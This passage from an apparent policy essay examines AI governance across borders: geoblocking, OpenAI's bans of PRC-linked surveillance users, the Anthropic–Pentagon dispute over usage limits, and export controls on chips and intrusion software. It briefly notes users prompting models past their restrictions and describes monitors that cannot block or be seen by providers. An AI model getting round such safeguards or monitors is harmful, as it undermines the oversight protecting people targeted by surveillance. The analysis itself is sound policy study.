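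Asking users where they are won't solve this. A chatbot that asks can give an honest user the right country's law, as Wang and Suresh recommended, but the Anne Frank ruling shows why a user's own statement of location is a poor barrier. A provider could locate people more reliably by combining network addresses with payment details and identity checks, but it would then hold more information about all its users, including dissidents whose governments might demand it.

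The content an AI provider has to block is also less definite. A court order against a social network can identify one post by its web address, while an order against an AI provider may cover answers that don't exist yet, in any wording. Albergotti points out that models are somewhat unpredictable and that users can get around their restrictions through prompting, so a model may give a forbidden answer even when the user's country has been correctly identified.

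Geoblocking therefore suits restrictions on what a user may read, if the provider discloses them. It lets a company obey one country's speech law without imposing that law on everyone else. Whether the company should obey the law still depends partly on human rights standards. Geoblocking outputs that injure other people mainly moves the requests to other countries, so only a rule that applies everywhere has much chance of preventing the harm.

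The police contractor's software harms other people. If the provider refused such work only in country B, it would block the contractor's request, which arrives through B. But the contractor could get the same program by connecting directly from A, so passengers from B would be no safer. OpenAI's red lines on persecution and mass surveillance would rule out the request from either country, if a reviewer judged that they cover flagging members of an ethnic minority.

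## Surveillance and military use: when the user is a state

States routinely do things that usage policies forbid ordinary users to do. Police track suspects, intelligence agencies read strangers' messages and armies design weapons. In most countries, a man who taps his neighbour's phone commits a crime, but a police officer with a warrant can do so legally. The officer has lawful authority, a state body's legal power to do what a private person may not.

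A specific agency holds this power for a specific purpose, and often can use it only against certain people and with someone else's prior approval. The power does not normally extend beyond the country's borders. A spy who copies files in a foreign ministry may have full authority under her own country's law while committing a serious crime under the law of the country she is in.

### How surveillance laws differ

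The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. The court must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2008 Congress added section 702, which has looser requirements for surveillance of foreigners abroad and lapses unless Congress renews it. The court reviews the general rules for this surveillance, normally once a year, but does not approve individual targets. The government may not use section 702 to target Americans or anyone in the United States, although it does collect Americans' messages to foreign targets.

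The EU's AI Act bars police from using AI to identify people from live camera footage in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. The member state must first pass a law allowing such use, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. The Act exempts national security work, so an intelligence agency, or a private company working for one, can run the same software on the same cameras without following these rules, though other laws may still restrict it.

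China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and assist intelligence work. Intelligence agencies may operate at home and abroad. They must complete "strict approval procedures" before using technical surveillance, but the law does not require court approval. They must also respect human rights. Chinese police also have powers under other statutes, such as the counter-terrorism law.

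| Law | What it covers | Who approves | Where protection is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISA section 702 | Foreigners outside the United States | A court approves the rules, officials choose the targets | Foreigners abroad |
| EU AI Act | Live identification by police in public places | A court or independent authority, for each use | National security work |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Intelligence work at home and abroad | Authorities, with no court required | Anyone an agency targets |

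A monitor can rarely check whether a user has lawful authority. An intelligence officer cannot paste a classified court order into a chatbot, and an impostor can easily claim to have one. In practice, the provider has to judge by what the user requests and who they seem to be.

### The accounts OpenAI banned

OpenAI has done this several times with users who appeared to work for Chinese state bodies. Its *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes the request behind the running case. A user who was probably connected to a government entity asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority from Xinjiang, in western China. The proposed system would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk, a category the proposal did not define.

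OpenAI banned other users at the same time. One wanted project plans for a tool that would scan six social networks for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Others asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The models returned only public information, which answered neither question. Another user asked for daily news relevant to China, including the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre.

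The next case involved operations abroad. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. The plan included fake social media accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online, though hardly anyone had viewed them.

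The user's other status reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on local machines. They also described reporting dissidents' social media accounts for invented violations, sometimes with fake evidence. A state can thus use a company's system for catching misuse to target the people it wants to silence.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers the June 2026 bans. Users in one group asked for a concept for a system that would monitor online opinion, collect "harmful" information about "key persons", store it and send risk alerts.

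| Report | Main request | What the model did | What OpenAI could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A proposal for a system to warn of Uyghurs' travel | OpenAI does not say | What technology the user intended, and whether the state had used such a tool |
| February 2026 | A plan to discredit a Japanese politician | Refused to plan it, but edited reports on other operations | How much of the activity in the user's reports had really happened |
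| June 2026 | A concept for a system to watch online opinion | Gave general advice on storing data, but none on collecting it | Which institution the users worked for |

OpenAI judged the surveillance requests by its own policy and by who the users seemed to be. It cited no Chinese law when it explained the October and June bans, although that law may well have authorised Chinese officials to watch travellers or social media. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, which gave it an easier ground for closing accounts there, but its reports concentrate on authoritarian surveillance and covert influence.

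The user's identity mattered much more for some requests than for others. The Uyghur proposal would be objectionable from anyone, because it singles out an ethnic group. A foreign correspondent might request the same news summary every morning, so the case against that user depended almost entirely on the apparent link to the state.

A user's link to a government is hard to prove. For the June group, OpenAI relied on clues such as the use of Chinese, connections through VPNs and vocabulary typical of China's public security system. Its descriptions have also become more certain. In October 2025 it described the user behind the Uyghur proposal as "likely connected to a government entity", but its June 2026 report attributes the request to "Chinese government entities" without giving new evidence. A reader who saw only the later report would think OpenAI had established more than it had.

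### Exceptions for government customers

A state user can also get more from a model than the public does. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the service to suit the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A health agency can have routine reasons to ask detailed questions about a dangerous virus that would be alarming from a stranger.

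The US military had wider exceptions. By January 2026, the military version of Anthropic's policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means to enforce those two bans. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk. But the monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. The company therefore depended on the military to interpret and keep its own promise.

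### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the existing law. For example, an agency that buys phone location records could use AI to reconstruct the movements of millions of people.

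The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was largely about who would set the limits and decide what they covered.

In a four-page memorandum giving the department's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the military "beyond what is in the law" and that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic had said officials would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,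 had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the bans. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might obtain Claude under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government order companies to fill defence contracts. Amodei refused, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic could not in good conscience provide the access it wanted. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

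### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main terms, which allow "all lawful purposes" but say the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Wording added on 2 March rules out intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including with personal data that the department buys. The department said its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

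OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own classifiers, and its staff with security clearances assist the department. OpenAI should therefore be able to detect at least some breaches that Anthropic could not have detected.

The weapons clause is weaker than OpenAI's summary of it. OpenAI's red lines include directing autonomous weapons, but the clause applies only where some rule already requires human control, and the department writes some of those rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. But the published wording gives a version date only for the department's directive on autonomous weapons. The surveillance clause is firmer because it explicitly covers data that an agency could buy.

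### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and the results differed.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Court of appeals in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a law on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law describes | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product and so deny its function |
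| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. Anthropic could not access or change a model once the military had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The day after the designation took effect, Michael had told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which was hard to reconcile with calling the company a hostile threat. Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she accepted that the department could choose its own AI supplier.

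Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". The appeals court took a similar view of that risk in No. 26-1049, where Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the other designation in a 2–1 decision. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, so it covers a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks. They also rejected the argument that Anthropic could not alter an installed model, because the military would need new versions and Anthropic would train those too.

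Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the judges left it to the president and the defence secretary to weigh such risks.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. As Bot Mutiny recounts, she noted that the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that the word means deliberate subversion and deception. In her view, the law does not reach a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. Her worry seems justified, because every large provider trains its models to refuse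 some requests, and the majority's reading could cover any of them.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They are harder to reconcile on free speech because the judges disagreed about why the government had acted.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the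 executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

Neither court decided whether the two uses would be lawful or whether Claude was reliable enough for them. Neither ruled that a supplier must serve every lawful purpose, because the government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Both cases concerned an American company and its own government, so they settle nothing about what a provider owes a foreign state.

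### The argument for leaving the limits to elected governments

The Pentagon's position is based on a more general argument about who should control surveillance and force:

1. Surveillance and war affect the whole public, so people who answer to the public should set the limits on them.
2. Elected governments answer to the public, and AI companies do not.
3. A supplier that forbids lawful uses takes part of this decision away from the government.

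Suppliers should therefore provide their models for every lawful use.

Few people in the dispute rejected the starting point. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and OpenAI's principles say that democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI.

Governments are more accountable than AI companies, but by less than it first appears. Voters can remove a president, legislators can question officials, and courts can stop a programme. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has comparable power over a usage policy. However, Hegseth set the "any lawful use" requirement in a memorandum, without a vote in Congress. Much surveillance is also secret, so voters can't judge it, and the people it harms seldom learn enough to sue. Until a court rules, the department's own lawyers largely decide what "lawful" means, which gives the department considerable influence over the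 limits on its own use of the model.

Whether a supplier takes a decision away from the government depends on how easily the government can replace that supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI signed within days. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from doing anything lawful, although the department allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. A sole supplier would have much more power, as would one that could switch off a model mid-operation. These are good reasons for the military to want more than one supplier and clear terms in advance, but they don't show that a supplier may never set terms.

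Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A government's sole right to decide when to go to war doesn't oblige every company to sell it weapons. A legislature could create that duty, and the Defense Production Act may already do so for some goods. Hegseth's threat to use that law suggests he did not think the department's authority over military decisions was enough to compel Anthropic.

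### Whether the argument covers every state

If an AI provider with customers in many countries had to serve every state's lawful surveillance, it would have to do much more, including helping to write the Uyghur warning proposal if Chinese law permits the system. Most people who side with the Pentagon would probably reject that result, and they can do so consistently because their argument relies on governments being elected and answerable to the public.

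Limiting the duty to elected governments excludes China, but elected governments may also want to watch foreigners, who cannot vote in their elections. Suppose a French agency wants to watch Americans and an American agency wants to watch the French. Both have lawful authority at home and answer to voters there. If a provider serves both agencies because they are accountable, it helps each agency watch people that agency does not answer to.

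The argument from elections is therefore strongest when a government acts on its own voters and weakest when it acts on foreigners. Anthropic's terms followed nearly the opposite pattern, restricting surveillance of Americans, who can vote on what their government does, and allowing foreign intelligence work against people who cannot. Anthropic can reply that domestic surveillance threatens elections themselves, because a government that watches its critics can weaken the opposition. That is a good reason to protect a state's own citizens, but it doesn't explain why foreigners should get less protection.

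### OpenAI's preference for accountable democracies

In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI says it expects to work with the United States and its allies, and describes American law and institutions as its most immediate framework. It acknowledges that some important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For those, strategic alignment may count but should not be decisive by itself. OpenAI will also consider human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular use, and it can still refuse a request from a state that qualifies.

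This explains why OpenAI can ban a Chinese police officer and supply the Pentagon without contradicting itself. It also avoids treating every statute as an equally good justification for surveillance. But OpenAI has to decide which governments are accountable enough, even though it says a small group of private actors should not decide how governments use AI. An American company also has commercial and legal reasons to judge its home state favourably. OpenAI says in its principles that decisions on individual cases will build up into a kind of case law, but it promises to share this only within the company, so a government that was turned down could not compare its treatment with anyone else's.

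The principles also protect some people much more than others. Their limit on mass domestic surveillance covers only a government's surveillance of "its own population or other people within its jurisdiction". Anthropic's ban and OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon protect narrower groups. The table applies the wording of each to mass surveillance by an American military agency.

| Person under surveillance | Anthropic's ban | Clause in OpenAI's contract | OpenAI's principles |
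|---|---|---|---|
| American citizen in Ohio | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| French student on a visa in Ohio | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| French citizen in Lyon | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

American law still gives the student in Ohio some protection, and OpenAI's principles separately exclude gross violations of human rights anywhere. But the three limits on surveillance don't stop the agency from monitoring everyone in Lyon.

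States could also get around such limits by cooperating. Suppose providers in two countries each forbid mass surveillance of their own country's people but allow it abroad. Each country's intelligence agency could monitor the other country's population, and the two could exchange the results. Everyone in both countries would then be under surveillance, although neither agency would have broken its provider's rule. A rule that protected people regardless of nationality, as human rights law tries to do, would close this gap, but it would also restrict foreign intelligence work that nearly every state considers legitimate.

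### Autonomous weapons without an agreed definition

The scope of a ban on autonomous weapons depends on how it defines them. The Pentagon's directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It doesn't prohibit such weapons, but it requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2022 working paper for UN talks, China suggested a much narrower category of unacceptable weapons, one feature of which is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A drone that picks its own targets but has a working off switch would be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but would lack that feature of China's category.

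OpenAI uses a standard close to the Pentagon's. It rejects systems that choose and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but people may set the type of target, the area and the duration in advance instead of approving each action. Reviewers could disagree about whether a drone that hunts tanks for an hour within a marked area meets this standard, since some might decide that an hour is too long for an officer's approval to remain meaningful.

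States have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty, and their November 2026 decision left the definition open. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. Until states agree on a definition, a provider that forbids autonomous weapons has to choose its own, and some of its government customers will use a different one.

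### The police contractor's lawful authority

In the running case, A's police may have lawful authority to check travellers against a watch-list. The contractor has that authority only if A's law lets the police delegate the work to a private company. A reviewer could ask for the statute and the contract and might receive genuine copies, but these would give the police no authority over passengers in B, where the same work is illegal.

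If the provider followed principles like OpenAI's, it would first ask whether A's government is accountable to its people. If not, the provider could refuse without studying A's law. If A is a democracy with working courts, its police might qualify as a customer, but the principles would probably still rule out this software, because they also exclude domestic uses that infer sensitive traits and use them to disadvantage people. If the provider in C instead adopted a limit like Anthropic's and barred only mass surveillance of C's own citizens, it would protect very few of the passengers on A's list.

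## Export controls: judging a tool by its end use and end user

Governments have long had to decide whether to allow the export of goods that are useful to both factories and armies, which export officials call dual use. A pump that moves acid in a fertiliser plant can do the same in a chemical weapons plant. Officials can't tell from examining a pump how it will be used, so they also ask who will use it (the end user) and what for (the end use). An AI provider has much the same problem with a model that finds flaws in software, because defenders and attackers both want it.

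### From the list to the licence

An exporter works through a series of questions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes most of the rules, and an advanced AI chip shows how they work:

1. Is the item on the control list? The list describes items in technical terms. It covers a data-centre chip if, for example, its "total processing performance" is at least 4,800. This figure multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on.
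2. Where is it going? The same chip may go freely to one country and need a licence for another.
3. Who will use it? Some buyers need a licence wherever they are.
4. What will they use it for? Work on weapons of mass destruction needs a licence even if the item is on no list.
5. If the rules call for a licence, should the government grant one? Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

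The fourth question usually depends on what the exporter knows. BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and it can infer that awareness when an exporter deliberately avoids finding out. It also publishes warning signs, such as a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. An exporter who notices a warning sign has to look into it before shipping.

| Question | What software can do | What remains |
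|---|---|---|
| Is it on the list? | Compare a specification with a threshold | Whether the specification is true, and what "specially designed" means |
| Where is it going? | Look up the country | Whether the item will stay there |
| Who will use it? | Compare names with lists | Who is behind an unfamiliar company |
| What is it for? | Flag an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business | What the buyer intends |
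| Should the state allow it? | Sort and route applications | A decision about security and foreign policy |

Even the first step can depend on trusting the customer. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describes BIS's concern that some chip designers had misstated their chips' performance and intended end use to the factories that made them. A program that compared the stated performance with the threshold would have cleared those orders. In January 2025 BIS therefore told the factories to investigate their customers more thoroughly.

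### Wassenaar and intrusion software

Many countries draw their export control lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has maintained common lists of weapons and dual-use goods since 1996. The United States, Russia and most EU countries belong to it, but China does not. Each member decides for itself whether to license a sale.

In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also extract or change data, or change a program's normal course so that it runs externally provided instructions. The controls covered products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The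 members were mainly concerned about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

Security researchers objected that the wording also covered their work. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and explains to the software's maker how the code works. If the maker is abroad, that explanation could be a controlled export. In May 2015, BIS proposed strict American rules based on the text. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Later that year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complexity. BIS did not adopt the proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate.

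In December 2017 the members revised the text. The controls on technology no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", which mean sharing information with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. The members also replaced "operation" and "communication" with the narrower "command and control". The changes helped researchers but made the list harder to automate, because software can't determine from the explanation of a flaw alone whether sharing it is exempt. Sending the explanation to the maker of the flawed software for repair is exempt, but sending it to a broker who sells flaws to spies may need a licence.

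States have since added their own tests. An American licence exception, in force since 2022, lets exporters send many security tools abroad without individual licences. It doesn't apply if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool against a computer system without its owner's authorisation. Exporters therefore have to consider whether the owner has authorised the use, which a provider's monitor also has to check when a tester says a hospital has hired her. The EU can require a licence even for unlisted surveillance tools if the exporter is aware that the buyer intends them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights.

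Licensing policy can also change while the software and its description on the list stay the same. Italy gave the Milan spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence, then revoked it in 2016. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, reportedly cut the number of countries its companies could sell cyber tools to from 102 to 37 in November 2021.

The controls also fit AI models badly. They cover products "specially designed" for intrusion, and a general-purpose model probably doesn't qualify, even if it writes exploits well.

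### Chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies

For years American officials held that renting out computing power was not an export. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley traces this position to a 2009 BIS opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia without one.

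Quartz (2026) reports questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia without the required licences. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so buying through a foreign subsidiary doesn't avoid it. The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using their chips for the time being, but Holland & Knight (2026) point out that it doesn't define the term.

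BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the rental route when it took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule again covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. BIS will decide applications case by case.

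Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million. An Nvidia H100 chip rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres networked to work as one, so operators can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

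The rule also applies after a chip is sold. Morrison Foerster explain that if a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may lose access to future exports.

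One exception depends entirely on end use. No licence is needed for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that people see in an online shop or on a social network. A customer could use the same kind of chip to run a recommender or to train a language model. A data centre operator can count the chips and look up the customer's parent company, but it probably has to rely on the customer's word for much of the rest unless it inspects the work itself, which customers have good commercial reasons to refuse.

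American licences can carry similar conditions. Since January 2026, BIS has considered some sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the conditions include independent testing in the United States, checks on customers and safeguards on remote access.

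### China's draft list

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies to its export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would ban some exports and require a licence for others. Public comment closed on 15 November.

The commerce ministry's explanation, reprinted on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 as *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), describes a proposed export ban on technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI would need a licence. China thus treats attack tools more strictly than tools that also serve defenders, although attackers need to find vulnerabilities too. Other bans depend on what a system was made from or whom it serves. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists among them the core technology of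 large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or core government work.

The draft applies when restricted technology leaves China. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, and could get a quick automatic licence for lower-risk cases, such as installing it on the company's own cloud abroad. Selling access through an app, a website or a programming interface (API) would not count as exporting the model, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers.

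This makes sense if the aim is to keep know-how from leaking, but it does little about what foreigners do with the models. A hacker abroad could use a restricted Chinese model through its API to search for vulnerabilities, and the export rules would not cover that. It would have to be handled under the provider's own policy and other Chinese laws.

Exporters must already register before they transfer the listed technologies. Under the announcement by China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), they register details of the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. According to 金融界's reprint, companies judge for themselves whether their technology is covered.

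### When using a model counts as an export

The United States briefly went much further than either of these rules. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from offering its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals in any country without a licence. The reason given was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services would use the models or obtain them from others (Freifeld, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), citing a copy of the letter that Bloomberg obtained, notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

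Anthropic suspended both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. The order depended on each user's nationality, which is hard to check for a company that mostly knows its users by an email address and a payment card. By November Anthropic was again offering a public Fable model.

No general rule replaced the order. The November rule removed the American list's entry for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That entry came from a January 2025 rule that the government never enforced. Under that rule, cloud companies were also expected, in some cases, to ask whether a customer meant to export a model it was training, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

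| Rule | Who has to check | What they have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| US rule of November 2026 | Chip suppliers and data centres | The customer's ultimate parent, how much computing power it gets, and whether it runs only a recommender |
| US order of June 2026 | Anthropic | Whether each user is a foreign national |
| US rule of January 2025, now rescinded | Cloud companies | Whether a customer will export the model it trains |
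| China's draft of October 2026 | Exporters of listed technology | Who receives it, where and for what use, but nothing about users of an API |

Only some of these questions concern what the customer will do. Officials use nationality and ownership as proxies for the customer's intentions, which are harder to check than a passport or a company register. As a result, many harmless users need permission that a harmful user with the right passport does not.

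### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would allow advanced chips to be exported only if they have a way of verifying their location. BIS's summary of the November rule mentions no such requirement and describes licences, customer checks and reports instead.

One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since network congestion also causes delays. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine.

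Chip functions that one state considers a safeguard can look like sabotage to another. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied building such functions. In December 2025, it announced optional software for locating its chips.

Location checks would help against smuggling but not against remote access. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the check would correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia.

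### How well end-use checks work

The known failures of export controls are large. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the smuggling.

Court cases show how the checks fail:

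- In December 2025 US prosecutors announced a case over at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips that smugglers had exported or tried to export. Workers had replaced the labels with those of an invented company. One man and his company pleaded guilty.
- In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia, which had bought about $2.5 billion worth. They allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to find. The prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.
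- Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million. It had sold its products to a Chinese military university under another name, and some of its employees knew who the real customer was.

The Cadence case is closest to an AI provider's situation, because the product was software and the seller had the relevant facts. Better name screening would not have been enough, because employees were using the alias themselves.

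Checks after delivery can fall behind even between allies. In January 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general found that $1.7 billion in sensitive American equipment sent to Ukraine required close tracking, and that records for about $1 billion of it were overdue. This is evidence of poor wartime record-keeping, but the audit did not investigate whether any equipment had been stolen or diverted.

Visits abroad also need the host country's consent. Before October 2022, Chinese officials often delayed American end-use checks. BIS then announced that it would restrict companies it could not visit within 60 days, and by December it had completed enough checks to take 25 Chinese companies off its list of unverified buyers. Cooperation improved once delays could lead to trade restrictions, but few AI companies could put similar pressure on a government.

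These figures are not error rates, because prosecutors count only the diversions they discover and nobody publishes how many honest buyers gave up because of the paperwork. But the cases show that a determined buyer can fake a declaration, a label and even a room full of machines.

### Licences and verification programmes

AI companies have begun to run something like their own licensing system. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, security professionals who verify their identity get fewer refusals, and companies can apply for a whole team. Anthropic also vets security testers. For biology, OpenAI offers approved life-science organisations a less restricted model through a special access programme. OpenAI still forbids verified security users from stealing data or testing systems without authorisation.

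| | Export licence | Provider's verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The exporter's government | The provider |
| What approval covers | Usually a named item, recipient and use | A person or organisation, for a type of work |
| Penalty for lying | Possible prison and fines | Usually loss of access |
| Later checks | Occasional visits | Monitoring of the requests themselves |

Both systems do the slow checks in advance, so a monitor doesn't have to investigate a user's identity in the seconds before it allows or blocks a request. The provider's main advantage over a licensing officer, who may never see the pump again, is that it can keep watching and notice when a verified hospital tester starts probing a bank.

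An export licence has more authority behind it than an AI provider's verification of its users, and lying to get one is riskier. Verification mainly establishes who somebody is, but a real biologist can have bad intentions, or someone else can steal their password. It probably also favours people whose employers the provider recognises. An independent researcher in Nairobi may do the same defensive work as someone at a large American security firm and find it much harder to prove that the work is defensive.

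Neither system settles whose definition of legitimate use applies. A government can license spyware for an ally's police, and a provider can approve a customer that another country considers a threat.

### The end use of the police contractor's software

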